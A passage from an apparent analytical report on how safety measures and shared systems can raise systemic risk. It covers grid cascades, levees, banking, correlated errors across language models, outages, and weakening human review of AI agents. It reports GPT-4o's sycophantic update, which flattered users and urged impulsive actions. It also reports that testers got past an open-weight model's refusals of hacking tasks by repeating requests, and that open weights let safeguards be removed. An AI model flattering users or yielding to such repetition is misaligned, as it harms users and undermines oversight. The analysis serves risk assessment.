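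In a 2004 conference paper, Newman, Carreras and colleagues found something similar for more reliable equipment. In their version of OPA, a line could start failing some way below its hard limit, and a failure led to an upgrade. When lines started failing at 80% of the limit, the largest blackouts were up to five times less likely than when lines worked perfectly up to the limit. One can read this as a benefit of keeping a 20% operating margin or as a drawback of having very reliable lines.

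Two later studies tested other measures. *Long-Term Effect of the n-1 Criterion on Cascading Line Outages* (Ren, Dobson and Carreras, 2008) examined a common rule that losing any single line must not overload another. *Effects of demand control on the complex dynamics* (Carreras, Tchawou Tchuisseu and colleagues, 2020) added sudden bursts of demand to the model and let smart devices postpone them when total demand was high.

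| Measure tested in OPA | Small blackouts or outages | Large blackouts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing line failures while fewer than ten lines are overloaded | Fewer | More | Dobson and colleagues |
| Lines that never fail below their limit, compared with a 20% margin | Fewer | Up to five times as likely | Newman and colleagues |
| Lower chance that any overloaded line fails | More | Fewer | Newman and colleagues |
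| Doubling every line | Little change in overall frequency | Almost 30% fewer | Newman and colleagues |
| Single-line rule, compared with upgrades only after blackouts | Fewer | Almost unchanged | Ren and colleagues |
| Postponing small bursts of demand | Fewer | No more likely | Carreras and colleagues |

Large blackouts increased only in the first two rows. In both, prevention removed events that would have led to an upgrade, but it did not help once a large cascade was under way. Making every overloaded line less likely to fail also removes some of those events, but it continues to help during a large cascade. Postponing demand moved load to hours when the grid had spare capacity, so average line loading stayed about the same as without the bursts. When the bursts were large, postponing demand still reduced blackouts but could not bring them down to the level of a grid with no bursts.

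A large average margin can still give poor protection. Under the single-line rule, average line loading was about 41% lower than when upgrades followed blackouts, and the grid had about four times as much line capacity per megawatt delivered. Yet large cascades were almost as common. The extra capacity was spread very unevenly, with some lines running at 10% of their limit and others at 95%.

Extra capacity may not stay unused. Newman and colleagues warn that if a second power line is added alongside the first, economic pressure could fill both, which might leave the grid more vulnerable than it was with one. Ren and colleagues compare this to widening a road, which relieves congestion only until drivers change their routes.

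### How far to trust the model

OPA leaves out voltage collapse, faulty protection equipment, human error and the timing of events, and its network layout never changes. Real utilities also respond to near misses and simulated blackouts, which should restore some margin before any customer loses power. A rival theory assumes that engineers have limited resources for stopping the spread of blackouts and place them as well as they can. It can also produce a power law, so the power law doesn't show that OPA's explanation is right. Dobson and colleagues leave open how close real grids are to the model's equilibrium.

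Preventing small blackouts doesn't always backfire in OPA, either. Newman, Carreras and colleagues report in *Exploring Complex Systems Aspects of Blackout Risk and Mitigation* that blackouts of all sizes may become rarer while the ratio of large to small ones stays the same. Total harm then falls by the same fraction as the number of blackouts.

A later simulation suggests that a little spare margin in the right place can greatly reduce the risk of cascades. It modelled an artificial 200-node grid running on the cheapest generation that met normal security rules. At 60% of normal demand, a few power stations supplied most of the electricity through a few heavily loaded lines. Cascades involving the five busiest lines accounted for 42% of the blackout risk, even though the grid as a whole was lightly loaded. Moving power equal to 1% of total demand off the critical lines cut the risk of cascades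 by up to 80%.

This doesn't contradict OPA, because the simulated grid was fixed and demand had no chance to fill the relieved lines again. At 140% of normal demand, however, relieving about 5% of the lines would have raised the risk, because their power would have moved to lines already close to their limits.

### Building behind levees

Floodplains provide evidence about people rather than simulated lines. A levee is an embankment that keeps a river off the land behind it. It stops the more common floods, but a rare large flood can still go over the top. Losses may then be as large as they would have been without the levee, or larger, because there may be more to destroy.

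Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, estimate that new levees raised the rate of residential development by more than 50% compared with areas that had no levee. The effect weakened over time but lasted for decades. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compares thousands of American levee systems with about 70 years of land-use data and finds that urban growth sped up more behind levees than in the surrounding counties. In some counties, however, growth slowed after a levee went up.

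A rival explanation is that towns build levees where they already expect to grow. Comparing protected land with its surroundings helps rule out a regional boom, but it can't fully rule out local plans that led to both the levee and the houses.

Even if the whole effect is real, the levee may still be worth building. A development rate 50% higher can lead to at most 50% more buildings than there would be without the levee. If flood damage grows in proportion to the number of buildings, the levee still lowers average losses as long as it prevents more than a third of the damage that floods would do to a given set of buildings (since 1.5 × ⅔ = 1). The new houses also give people somewhere to live. The levee is less worthwhile if a large flood destroys so much at once that rebuilding takes much longer.

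Levees can also reduce the insurance that helps pay for recovery. Vinnakota and Ziff (2023), in *Levees*, studied 165 American levees and found that building them reduced flood insurance purchases by 20%. Some levees are later officially accredited, which lowers insurance prices and relaxes the requirement to buy cover. Accreditation caused no further change in purchases, so households seem to have responded mainly to the levee itself.

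Households that dropped their flood insurance may have had good reason to, since it is worth less to a household that is less likely to flood. Others may have thought the danger was gone. Either way, if water does go over the levee, fewer households will have a policy to pay for repairs. Vinnakota and Ziff estimate that households spent $1.9 billion less on insurance in total.

### Calm before banking crises

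The economist Hyman Minsky argued that financial stability leads to crises by making people more confident. In his account, lenders are cautious after a crisis, and most borrowers can repay both interest and principal out of their income. After years with few defaults, this caution looks wasteful, and borrowers take on loans whose interest they can pay but whose principal they have to keep refinancing. Eventually some can't even cover the interest unless the things they bought keep rising in price. A small rise in interest rates, which cautious borrowers would have survived, then forces many of them to sell at once, and prices collapse.

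In *Learning from History* (2018), the economists Jon Danielsson, Marcela Valenzuela and Ilknur Zer tested part of this argument using data from 60 countries, going back as far as 211 years. Long periods of unusually low stock-market volatility (how much prices fluctuate) predicted banking crises, though the level of volatility itself did not. These periods also preceded a build-up of lending and debt. The pattern had some predictive power even for crises outside the data used to estimate it.

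This supports Minsky, but low interest rates could produce both calm markets and rapid lending without either causing the other. The study is evidence that people take more risk when things go well, but the calm didn't come from any particular safety measure, so it is weak evidence on whether a given rule or safeguard made them do so.

### Do people check AI less as it improves?

An AI agent carries out tasks by taking actions itself, such as editing files or sending messages. Much of its spare margin is human attention, because a person reviewing its actions can stop a failure before it does harm. If people review less as agents improve, some of that margin disappears.

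Data from one widely used agent suggest that people give it more freedom as they gain experience with it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, examined how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people who had used it for around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Many of them seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble instead. That can work well when someone is actually watching and the agent's actions are easy to undo.

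In the same study, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 per session to 3.3. This fits the feedback, but people who are as careful as ever would also correct a better agent less often. The longest uninterrupted runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. They grew steadily instead of jumping when new models came out, so better models were probably not the only cause. Growing trust, harder tasks or product improvements could also have contributed. People who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session, which would bias the comparison between new and experienced users.

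AI use can also grow without trust. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of software developers, 84% used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share who distrusted the tools' accuracy rose from 31% to 46%. Some developers apparently delegate because employers or competitors push them to, and a warning about overconfidence won't help them much.

These figures show people handing over more work, but not whether the remaining margin is too thin, which depends on how many errors get past review. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes a week, 1% of which contain a serious error, and reviewers check every change and catch 80% of the errors. Two of the ten errors get through. Then a better model cuts the error rate to 0.1%, and the firm raises its output to 10,000 changes a week while the same reviewers still check 1,000. There are still ten errors a week, but the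 reviewers see only about one of them, so about nine get through.

The error rate has fallen by 90%, but more than four times as many errors reach users. The firm also gets ten times as much work done, and each change is less than half as likely to contain an undetected error (0.09% instead of 0.2%). The firm may be better off overall if staff can easily repair nine errors a week, but it is worse off if that workload overwhelms them or they have lost the skill to make repairs.

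### What to track, and when a minimum margin helps

An assessor should measure the margin directly instead of inferring it from the failure rate. The most useful signs are:

- **Load at the weakest points.** An average can hide them, as it did on the lightly loaded grid where five lines carried much of the risk. For AI, these points may be a few reviewers or one service on which many others depend.
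- **Unreviewed actions, sorted by how hard they are to undo.** A rise in automatic approval matters much less for drafts than for payments or deleted records.
- **Reserves for recovery compared with the amount at stake.** These include backups, repair staff and insurance. If use doubles while reserves stay the same, the margin has shrunk even though nobody cut anything.
- **What causes people to add capacity.** If every increase in the past followed a failure, fewer failures will probably mean fewer increases.

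One can separate the effect of the measure from ordinary growth by comparing these signs with those in similar organizations that didn't adopt it. The levee studies similarly compare protected land with unprotected land.

A minimum margin breaks the feedback if it depends on current load and not on recent failures. The single-line rule for power grids does this, since a grid must meet it even after years without a blackout. The international Basel III banking standards go further by letting national authorities require banks to hold extra capital when credit is growing too fast, normally up to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, and lift the requirement in a downturn. The margin then grows during good years, when Minsky would expect banks to run it down.

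The rule also has to cover the failures that matter. The single-line rule made little difference to large cascades in OPA because it covers only the loss of one line at a time. A comparable rule for AI agents could cap the number of hard-to-undo actions per reviewer, so a firm that wanted its agents to do more would have to hire reviewers or make the actions easier to reverse. The cap would need to apply across all of the firm's agents, since a limit on each agent would only encourage the firm to run more of them.

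Activity can also move to places the rule doesn't cover. In 1982, the United States ended federal incentives for building in designated areas along its Atlantic and Gulf coasts. Development density in those areas was 85% lower than it would otherwise have been, but development in neighboring areas rose by 20%. The effect on total harm from storms depends on how exposed the neighboring land was.

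## Check whether the systems would fail together

Spare margin usually covers the failure of a few systems while the rest keep working. A hospital whose AI scheduler breaks can send patients to a neighboring hospital, unless that hospital uses the same scheduler and has lost it too. An assessor therefore needs to know both how often each system fails and how often systems fail together.

In a *monoculture*, many users rely on the same model, or on models that share the same weaknesses. It can begin as a safety measure. If one model has a better record than the others, each user becomes safer by switching to it, and a regulator that examines users one at a time has no reason to object.

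### The regulator's dilemma

Banking regulators faced this problem before it came up in AI. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) modelled a conflict between the safety of each bank and that of the banking system. A bank that spreads its money over several assets is less likely to fail. But if many banks do so in similar ways, the same losses can make them all fail, and the economic damage tends to grow faster than the number of failed banks.

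An example with two banks, two assets and invented numbers shows the dilemma. Each year, each asset has a 10% chance of losing 40% of its value and a 2% chance of losing 80%, independently of the other asset. A bank fails if it loses more than a quarter of its money.

- **Each bank buys a different asset.** Either kind of loss ruins the bank, so each has a 12% chance of failing. Both fail only if both assets fall, which has a probability of 0.12² = 1.44%.
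- **Both banks split their money equally between the assets.** If one asset falls by 40%, each bank loses only 20% and survives. The banks fail if either asset loses 80% or if both lose 40%, which has a probability of 4.96%. Since they own the same things, they always fail together.

Splitting the money cuts each bank's risk by more than half, but it makes a double failure more than three times as likely. Let *J* be the harm from losing both banks, measured in units of the harm from losing one. When the banks buy different assets, exactly one fails in 21.12% of years, so the two arrangements do equal harm if

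**0.2112 + 0.0144*J* = 0.0496*J***

This gives *J* = 6, so identical diversification is better for society unless losing both banks does more than six times as much harm as losing one.

Having more assets to choose from can remove the dilemma. With four such assets, each bank could split its money between a different pair. Each would still have a 4.96% chance of failing, but both would fail in only 0.25% of years. Beale and colleagues recommended this kind of "diverse diversification". According to Harvard Gazette's *A plan for better banking*, Beale wanted regulators to set each bank's required capital partly by how much its investments add to systemic risk. He also warned that more uniform global regulation could make the next crash much worse.

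*Inefficient Diversification* (Bimpikis and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2012) models banks and their depositors. In the model, the dilemma arises only if the banks draw on a common pool of assets and the depositors mind one large loss more than several small ones that add up to the same amount. If depositors care only about their average loss, they don't mind whether banks fail together or separately.

Bimpikis and Tahbaz-Salehi also describe two related models. In one, by Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, joint failures cost more because the financial system recovers from them more slowly. In the other, by Acharya and Yorulmazer, banks deliberately take similar risks because a government is more likely to rescue them if they fail together. Expecting help with recovery can therefore encourage a monoculture.

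Later work found signs of this similarity in real banks. Central Banking's *Individual bank diversification can increase systemic risk, researchers find* describes a study of Japanese regional banks by Hirakata, Kido and Thum. None of these banks is large enough to threaten the system alone, but they become more alike as they diversify, and the researchers conclude that they could be "systemic as a herd". The banks did not actually collapse together, so this is evidence only about their exposure to common risks. However, total risk also rose in the simulation in *Systemic Risk Analysis of Multi-Layer Financial Network System* when banks specialized by holding more of their assets in a single market.

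### Ten services, with ten models or one

The same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose ten hospitals each run an AI service. They can use ten independent models, each with a 10% chance of failing in a given year, or they can all use one better-tested model with a 2% chance. The shared model is safer for every hospital, and it reduces the expected number of service failures from 1 to 0.2 a year.

If harm grows with the square of the number of services that fail at once, one failure does one unit of harm and ten together do 100. For the independent models, the expected harm is the variance of the number of failures plus the square of its mean, or 10 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 1² = 1.9 units. For the shared model, it is 0.02 × 10² = 2.0 units, which is slightly higher even though failures are 80% rarer.

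But if a single failure is enough to cause a disaster, such as a model giving someone working instructions for a biological weapon, the shared model is safer. Ten independent models then have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of causing the disaster within a year, compared with 2% for the shared model.

*Joint-loss harm* becomes severe when many systems fail at once and no substitute is left. *Weakest-link harm* can occur when only one system fails. Sharing one model across many systems (monoculture) raises the risk of joint-loss harm, but it lowers the risk of weakest-link harm as long as the shared model is more reliable than the models it replaces. A service can be exposed to both, as when a hospital's model could either go offline or leak patient records, so an assessor should calculate the two risks separately.

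Harm can grow with the square of the number of simultaneous failures when repairs have to queue. Suppose a single crew needs one day to repair each hospital's system. Ten failures at different times cause ten days of lost service in total. If all ten happen at once, the hospitals lose 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 days, because each hospital has to wait for the ones repaired before it. A shared model avoids the queue if its provider can fix it once for everybody.

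More generally, suppose *N* services use independent models that each fail with probability *p*. Under the square rule, switching to a shared model that fails with probability *q* reduces harm only if

**q < p² + p(1 − p) ÷ N**

With ten services and *p* = 10%, the limit is 1.9%, so the shared model in the example fails slightly too often to meet it. With 1,000 services the limit is about 1%, which is the chance that two particular independent models both fail in the same year. The shared model has to be more reliable as more services use it, though the requirement levels off.

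These figures count services that fail in the same year as being down at the same time. If each failure lasts only a day, independent failures will almost never overlap, and the ten models will cause about 1.0 unit of harm instead of 1.9. Fast repair can't prevent overlap when the ten services share a model, because they all go down at the same moment.

Ten different models may also share a component, such as a data center. Suppose each model still fails in 10% of years, including 2% of years in which the shared component fails and takes down all ten.

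| | Ten independent models | One shared model | Ten models with a shared component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per year | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Expected harm under the square rule | 1.9 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Chance that all ten fail | 1 in 10 billion | 2% | 2% |
| Chance that at least one fails | 65% | 2% | 58% |

Ten models with a shared component are at least as bad as the single model in every row. The hospitals lose the single model's reliability and are still just as likely to have all their systems fail at once.

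### Failures of a shared component

In 1970, a fungal disease called southern corn leaf blight destroyed about 15% of the US corn crop, worth around $1 billion at the time. Farmers had planted many hybrids, but roughly 85% of the corn had the same type of cytoplasm, the part of a cell outside the nucleus. Seed companies liked this "Texas" cytoplasm because it made the plants' male flowers sterile, so workers no longer had to remove them by hand. It also made the plants highly vulnerable to a new strain of the fungus.

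Recovery was quick because substitutes existed. Breeders still had seed lines with ordinary cytoplasm, and they grew more seed over the winter in warmer places. Seed companies went back to removing the flowers by hand. There wasn't enough new seed for everyone in 1971, but the weather was less favorable to the fungus, and the harvest was larger than before the blight. The blight is a real example of the table's last column, in which products that look different share one weak part. It isn't evidence that a safety measure backfired, because the Texas cytoplasm had spread to save labor.

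The CrowdStrike outage began with a safety measure. On July 19, 2024, the security company sent a faulty update to software that protects Windows computers from attack. The update disabled about 8.5 million devices (Cueto, 2026, *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*). These were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but they included machines at airlines, hospitals and banks. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage directly cost the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion.

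CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then, many computers were crashing every time they started, so they could not download the correction. Technicians had to start these machines in a special mode and delete a file, and on encrypted machines they first had to find a recovery key. Ten technicians who each need 15 minutes per machine could repair 40 machines in an hour, but would need 100 hours to repair 4,000. By July 25, about 97% of the company's Windows installations were online again. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights over five days, while other airlines with the same software recovered sooner.

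CrowdStrike had sent the update to all customers at once to protect them from new attacks as soon as possible. It later introduced staged releases, in which a small group of computers gets each update first. The other computers get the new protection a little later, but a bad update disables fewer machines, and technicians can repair them sooner.

### How independent are real language models?

Research on AI monoculture began with wrong decisions rather than outages. In 2021, the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan published a mathematical model of *algorithmic monoculture*. As *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) summarizes their result, welfare can fall when many decision makers adopt the same algorithm, even if it is better than any alternative each of them has. For example, two employers who use the same ranking will overlook the same good applicants. If they judge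 separately and a little less accurately, one may hire someone the other missed.

In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to measure how often separate systems reject the same people. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), their work supports the "component sharing hypothesis", that systems built on the same model or data tend to reject the same people.

Raghavan has since questioned the case against monoculture in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). He and Hedden argue that a quick analogy with crop failure isn't enough to condemn it. They doubt that it makes people more likely to be rejected everywhere, and they think that concerns about people's agency count both for and against it. They discuss decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, so their paper doesn't settle whether a shared model makes outages or accidents worse.

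*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On another set, answered by 349 models, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same basic design made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

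Random choice is a weak comparison, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Accurate models also get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors are mostly on hard or badly written questions, where anyone might make the same mistake. Both effects could make models look more alike than they are. But if users' questions also have tempting wrong answers, the models will still fail together.

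Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, only 0.75²⁰ = 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a different model, about 20% got none, though some of them may have been unsuitable. In a second simulation, employers competed to fill one post each. They did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model, and best when they used the latest model from each company. The latest models made more similar errors than a random selection of models, but they were accurate enough to make up for it.

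Several 2026 studies measured error correlation, which is 0 if two models' errors are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly. One of these, *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used models to judge other models' answers. On one benchmark, the errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, was only 0.07.

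For someone choosing a backup, the correlation matters because it changes the chance that the backup fails when the main model does. If both have the same failure rate *p* and their failures have correlation *ρ*, that chance is

**p + ρ(1 − p)**

If the main model and its backup each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, the backup fails in 10% of the cases where the main model fails. This rises to 16% if their failures have a correlation of 0.07, and to 48% if the correlation is 0.42. A backup that fails 20% of the time but has a correlation of only 0.07 with the main model would fail in about 28% of those cases. A less reliable model can therefore be a better backup if its weaknesses differ from the main model's.

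Buying models from different companies seems to add less independence than one might expect. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models to estimate unknown quantities. Different models' errors correlated at 0.37 to 0.60 across four data sets, and errors were not distinguishably more alike among models from the same family. This fits the judging results, though Kim and colleagues found that sharing a company had a modest effect.

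The same pair can also look independent in one test and strongly correlated in another. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), Claude and Gemini had an error correlation of 0.12 over 62 tasks, while a cluster of eight other models averaged 0.90. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which tested forecasts on 568 questions, Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.74, and the average among three companies' models was 0.77. Human forecasters in earlier research, who answered different questions, typically had correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. Some of the models' correlation is due to forecasting itself, since a surprising event makes almost every forecaster wrong in the same direction. So an assessor can't assume that two models will be independent on a hospital's tasks just because they were independent on other tasks.

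Shared errors can matter more when AI agents respond to one another. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) studies financial markets made up of such agents. Adding more agents usually averages out individual errors but not shared ones. When the agents' trades move the market they are reacting to, those shared errors can build up.

The rules of a market may help it recover from this. In the simulated freight market of *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, AI agents began with an extreme consensus about which carriers to use. How long the consensus lasted depended on the market's institutions rather than on which models the agents used, because prices, capacity and ratings responded to the agents' choices. For example, if a popular carrier fills up or becomes expensive, even identical agents have a reason to choose another.

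### Weaknesses behind different suppliers

In November 2026, Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published a report on failures that could spread through many businesses at once. University of St. Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026) summarizes its main concern as hidden weaknesses shared by AI systems that appear independent. The report distinguishes two ways for this to happen:

- **Concentration** means that many organizations depend on the same provider, model or infrastructure, so one disruption affects them all.
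- **Correlation** means that separate systems make similar mistakes because they have similar data, assumptions or decision logic. They can do so with no common supplier and no outage.

Using several suppliers reduces concentration only if they don't depend on the same cloud service or underlying model, and it reduces correlation only if their models have different weaknesses. Correlated failures are also harder to notice, because every system keeps running. Evidence may appear only gradually, as complaints, insurance claims or lawsuits at separate companies, which lengthens recovery.

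The report is better evidence of what worries experts than of how large the danger is. The researchers interviewed 50 people, including 36 Zurich executives. They did not measure how often such failures happen or what they cost, as Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) points out. As an insurer, Zurich has good reason to study the problem, because one shared weakness could lead many of its customers to claim at once, but it also sells protection against AI risks.

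The report treats insurability as a sign of whether a risk is still manageable. Possible warning signs include rising premiums, lower limits on cover and more exclusions. Cueto reports that in August 2026 several insurers were mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies apply to AI instead of adding exclusions, which suggests there was no general alarm. But insurers can be slow to recognize a new risk, and few have had to pay for a large joint AI failure.

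### How to measure common failure

The average correlation between pairs of models is a poor guide to how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three services each fail in 10 years out of 100, and each pair fails together in two of those years. If all three fail in the same two years, the chance of losing all of them in a given year is 2%. But that chance is zero if each pair fails together in a different two years, because the third service is then still working.

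*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) recommends giving all the models the same tasks and counting how often they all fail. All 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). A standard statistical model based on correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.1%. The gap grew as Chen added more models, which suggests that a few problems are too hard for almost any model.

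The form of the test also matters, because multiple choice gives every model a chance to guess correctly and so can hide a common weakness. Chen found that none of 130 multiple-choice science questions defeated all the models. When the models had to answer such questions in their own words, all of them failed on 10 out of 79. An assessor should test models the way people will use them.

Joint failures are rare, so these tests also need to be large. If no joint failure occurs in *n* independent tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, so ruling out a rate of 1% with reasonable confidence takes about 300 tasks without one.

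It also helps to know whether two models make the same mistakes because they are unusually alike or just because the wrong answers are tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes the cases where at least one of two models is wrong and measures how often both give the same wrong answer. It then compares the result with the rate expected from the two models' error rates and from how often other models share a wrong answer on the same question. A high score after this correction suggests a common source, such as shared training data. You can't always tell from product names whether models have a common source. Kim and colleagues found that a model sold by Google and one sold by the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

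Users may not get the right answer from a group of models even when one of them has it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that, on 98.4% of questions, at least one was right. A majority vote among them was right on only 84.3%, worse than the best single model's 90.5%, because the models that failed usually chose the same wrong answer. Chen likewise found that simple voting among models of unequal quality was on average worse than using the best of them, though mixing models of similar quality helped slightly. Diversity is more useful as a backup for outages, when everyone can see which system has stopped. When models give wrong answers, users also need a way to tell which model to believe.

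Task tests don't cover infrastructure failures, so an assessor can also compare providers' outage records and count the hours when more than one was down. Zurich recommends that organizations trace their dependencies beyond their direct suppliers and test whether they can override AI decisions or switch to an alternative. *Micro-prudential regulation and banks' systemic risk* (De Haan, Jin and Zhou, 2019) splits each bank's systemic risk into the bank's own risk and its link to the rest of the system, which is a useful way to organize the results. A new AI safety measure can lower a model's own risk while strengthening its link to others, and a single reliability score would not show both changes.

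A switching drill should also be large enough to test capacity. If ten companies plan to move to the same backup provider during an outage, each can pass its own drill, but the provider may be unable to serve all ten at once.

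## Check what central control does to repair

*Centralized deployment*, in which a few providers supply AI and can monitor, change or withdraw it, makes some failures easier to repair and others harder. If ten hospitals rent the same model from one provider, they can all lose it on the same day, but the provider can also repair it remotely for all of them at once.

### A bad update, withdrawn in four days

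In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) suggests that several changes had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. One change rewarded the model in training for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

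The rollout ended on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives in every conversation. This change fixed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Recovery took about four days, and half of that passed before the company recognized the failure.

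Users did not have to do anything to get OpenAI's fix, whereas technicians had to repair many computers one at a time after the CrowdStrike outage. But OpenAI could not undo any decision that people had already made on the model's advice.

Central control also spread the fault. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and a single default personality, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If ten providers had shared those users equally, a fault at one of them would have reached 50 million people, but any of the ten could have made such a mistake. If each were as error-prone as OpenAI, the expected number of people affected would be the same. Whichever arrangement repaired faults faster would then do less harm, unless harm grows faster than the number of people affected at once.

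The repair depended on OpenAI noticing the problem and agreeing that it was one. Before the launch, its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update. It has since said it will treat such problems as a reason to block a launch.

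### When the provider is what breaks

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power that thousands of other businesses depend on. On the night of October 19, 2025, one of its database services, DynamoDB, became unreachable in an important group of data centers in Virginia. AWS attributes the outage to a hidden timing error in the automation that maintains DynamoDB's DNS records, which tell other computers where to find the service. The error left the record for the database's main address empty.

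AWS had designed the automation for resilience, and it could recover from many problems by itself. But it could not repair the empty record, so engineers had to do that by hand. Constellation Research's *AWS delivers outage post mortem* concluded that automation had both caused the outage and made recovery harder.

The failure spread because other AWS services relied on the same database. InfoQ (2025) lists the launch of new virtual servers among the functions that stopped working. AWS restored the database in under three hours, but server launches took about 14 hours to return to normal. While the database was down, the system that manages the servers lost contact with many of them. It became overloaded when it tried to reach them all again, and AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this.

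Customers could not repair any of it. Those who kept a working copy of their data in another region could switch to it, and the rest had to wait. The outage started a debate among engineers about using several regions or leaving the public cloud. But it doesn't show that businesses would be safer with their own servers. Those also break down, and the team repairing them is often much smaller, whereas AWS fixed the database for all its customers.

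A second region also helps only if the failure stays in the first. Both copies could become unavailable at once if a faulty update went to every region, or if AWS closed the customer's account over a dispute.

### How large should a shared system be?

The connections in a shared system can let its parts help one another, but they can also spread a failure. Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2014), in *Does size matter?*, compared these effects in power grids. They used the OPA blackout model to simulate single grids of up to 1,600 nodes and, for each, a set of separate 100-node grids with the same total size.

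The connected grids had fewer blackouts than the separate ones, because they had more power stations to draw on and more routes to each customer. The average blackout cut off about the same share of demand in both. But the largest connected grids had rare, very large blackouts, while the separate grids had more medium-sized ones.

The better arrangement depends on how harm grows with the size of a blackout. If harm is proportional to the power lost, the connected grid does better, since it has fewer blackouts of the same average size. Carreras and colleagues assumed that a blackout's duration is proportional to its size, so harm grows with the square of the power lost. The case against very large grids depends on this assumption, but they had no direct data on durations.

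Under the square rule, connecting the grid helped up to a certain size and then made things worse. That size depended on how often an overloaded line failed and passed its load to others. With a 7.5% chance of failure, connection helped most at about 230 nodes, and separate grids became the better choice at about 500. With a 3.7% chance, these figures rose to about 330 and 1,000. At 0.9%, the estimated best size was about 1,900 nodes, larger than any grid in the study.

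A shared system can therefore be larger if its operator is good at stopping failures from spreading. Carreras and colleagues suggest a possible compromise in which regions are strongly connected internally but only weakly connected to each other. An AI provider could similarly run its service in several regions that share spare computing power but get updates at different times, as in CrowdStrike's staged releases.

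In *Size and complexity in model financial systems*, Arinaminpathy, Kapadia and May (2012) simulated a banking system in which one bank's failure hurts others in three ways: the bank defaults on its debts, the assets it held lose value, and banks stop lending to one another. Each of these also lowers confidence, which makes the others worse.

Princeton University's *In financial ecosystems, big banks trample economic habitats and spread fiscal disease* (2012) gives results for a system of eight large banks and 192 small ones. When a large bank failed, the whole system collapsed more than 16% of the time. When a small bank failed, the system never collapsed, and more than three other banks failed less than 2% of the time. The danger was greater in a version with three large banks, each 250 times the size of a small one.

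Kapadia cautions that the model can't give quantitative estimates. It is meant to show that a bank twice as large does more than twice as much damage when it fails. The researchers recommend that large banks hold more capital relative to their size. A similar rule for AI would require a provider to keep more backup capacity and run drills more often as more essential services came to depend on it.

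The simulation begins with a failure, so it can't show how often large banks fail. Baron, Schularick and Zimmermann (2023) assembled records of more than 11,000 banks in 17 economies since 1870. In related slides, Baron (2026) reports that the five largest banks in each country rarely fail in a crisis and usually emerge with a larger share of the market. He raises several possible explanations, including less risk-taking, the advantages of size and government help. If government help is the main reason, these banks survive partly because someone outside them can repair the damage. Many AI providers have no equivalent of a central bank to step in.

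### A model that nobody can recall

OpenAI could withdraw its update because GPT-4o ran only on computers under its control. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this, because copies run on other people's computers.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), explains how a developer's control differs between closed and open-weight models. The developer of a closed model can detect misuse, improve safeguards after someone gets around them, cut off a user or withdraw the model. A developer who publishes a model's weights loses these options permanently, because people can copy the model to private computers that nobody monitors and remove its safeguards. In AISI's tests, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, but the testers got past these refusals by repeating the request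 a few times.

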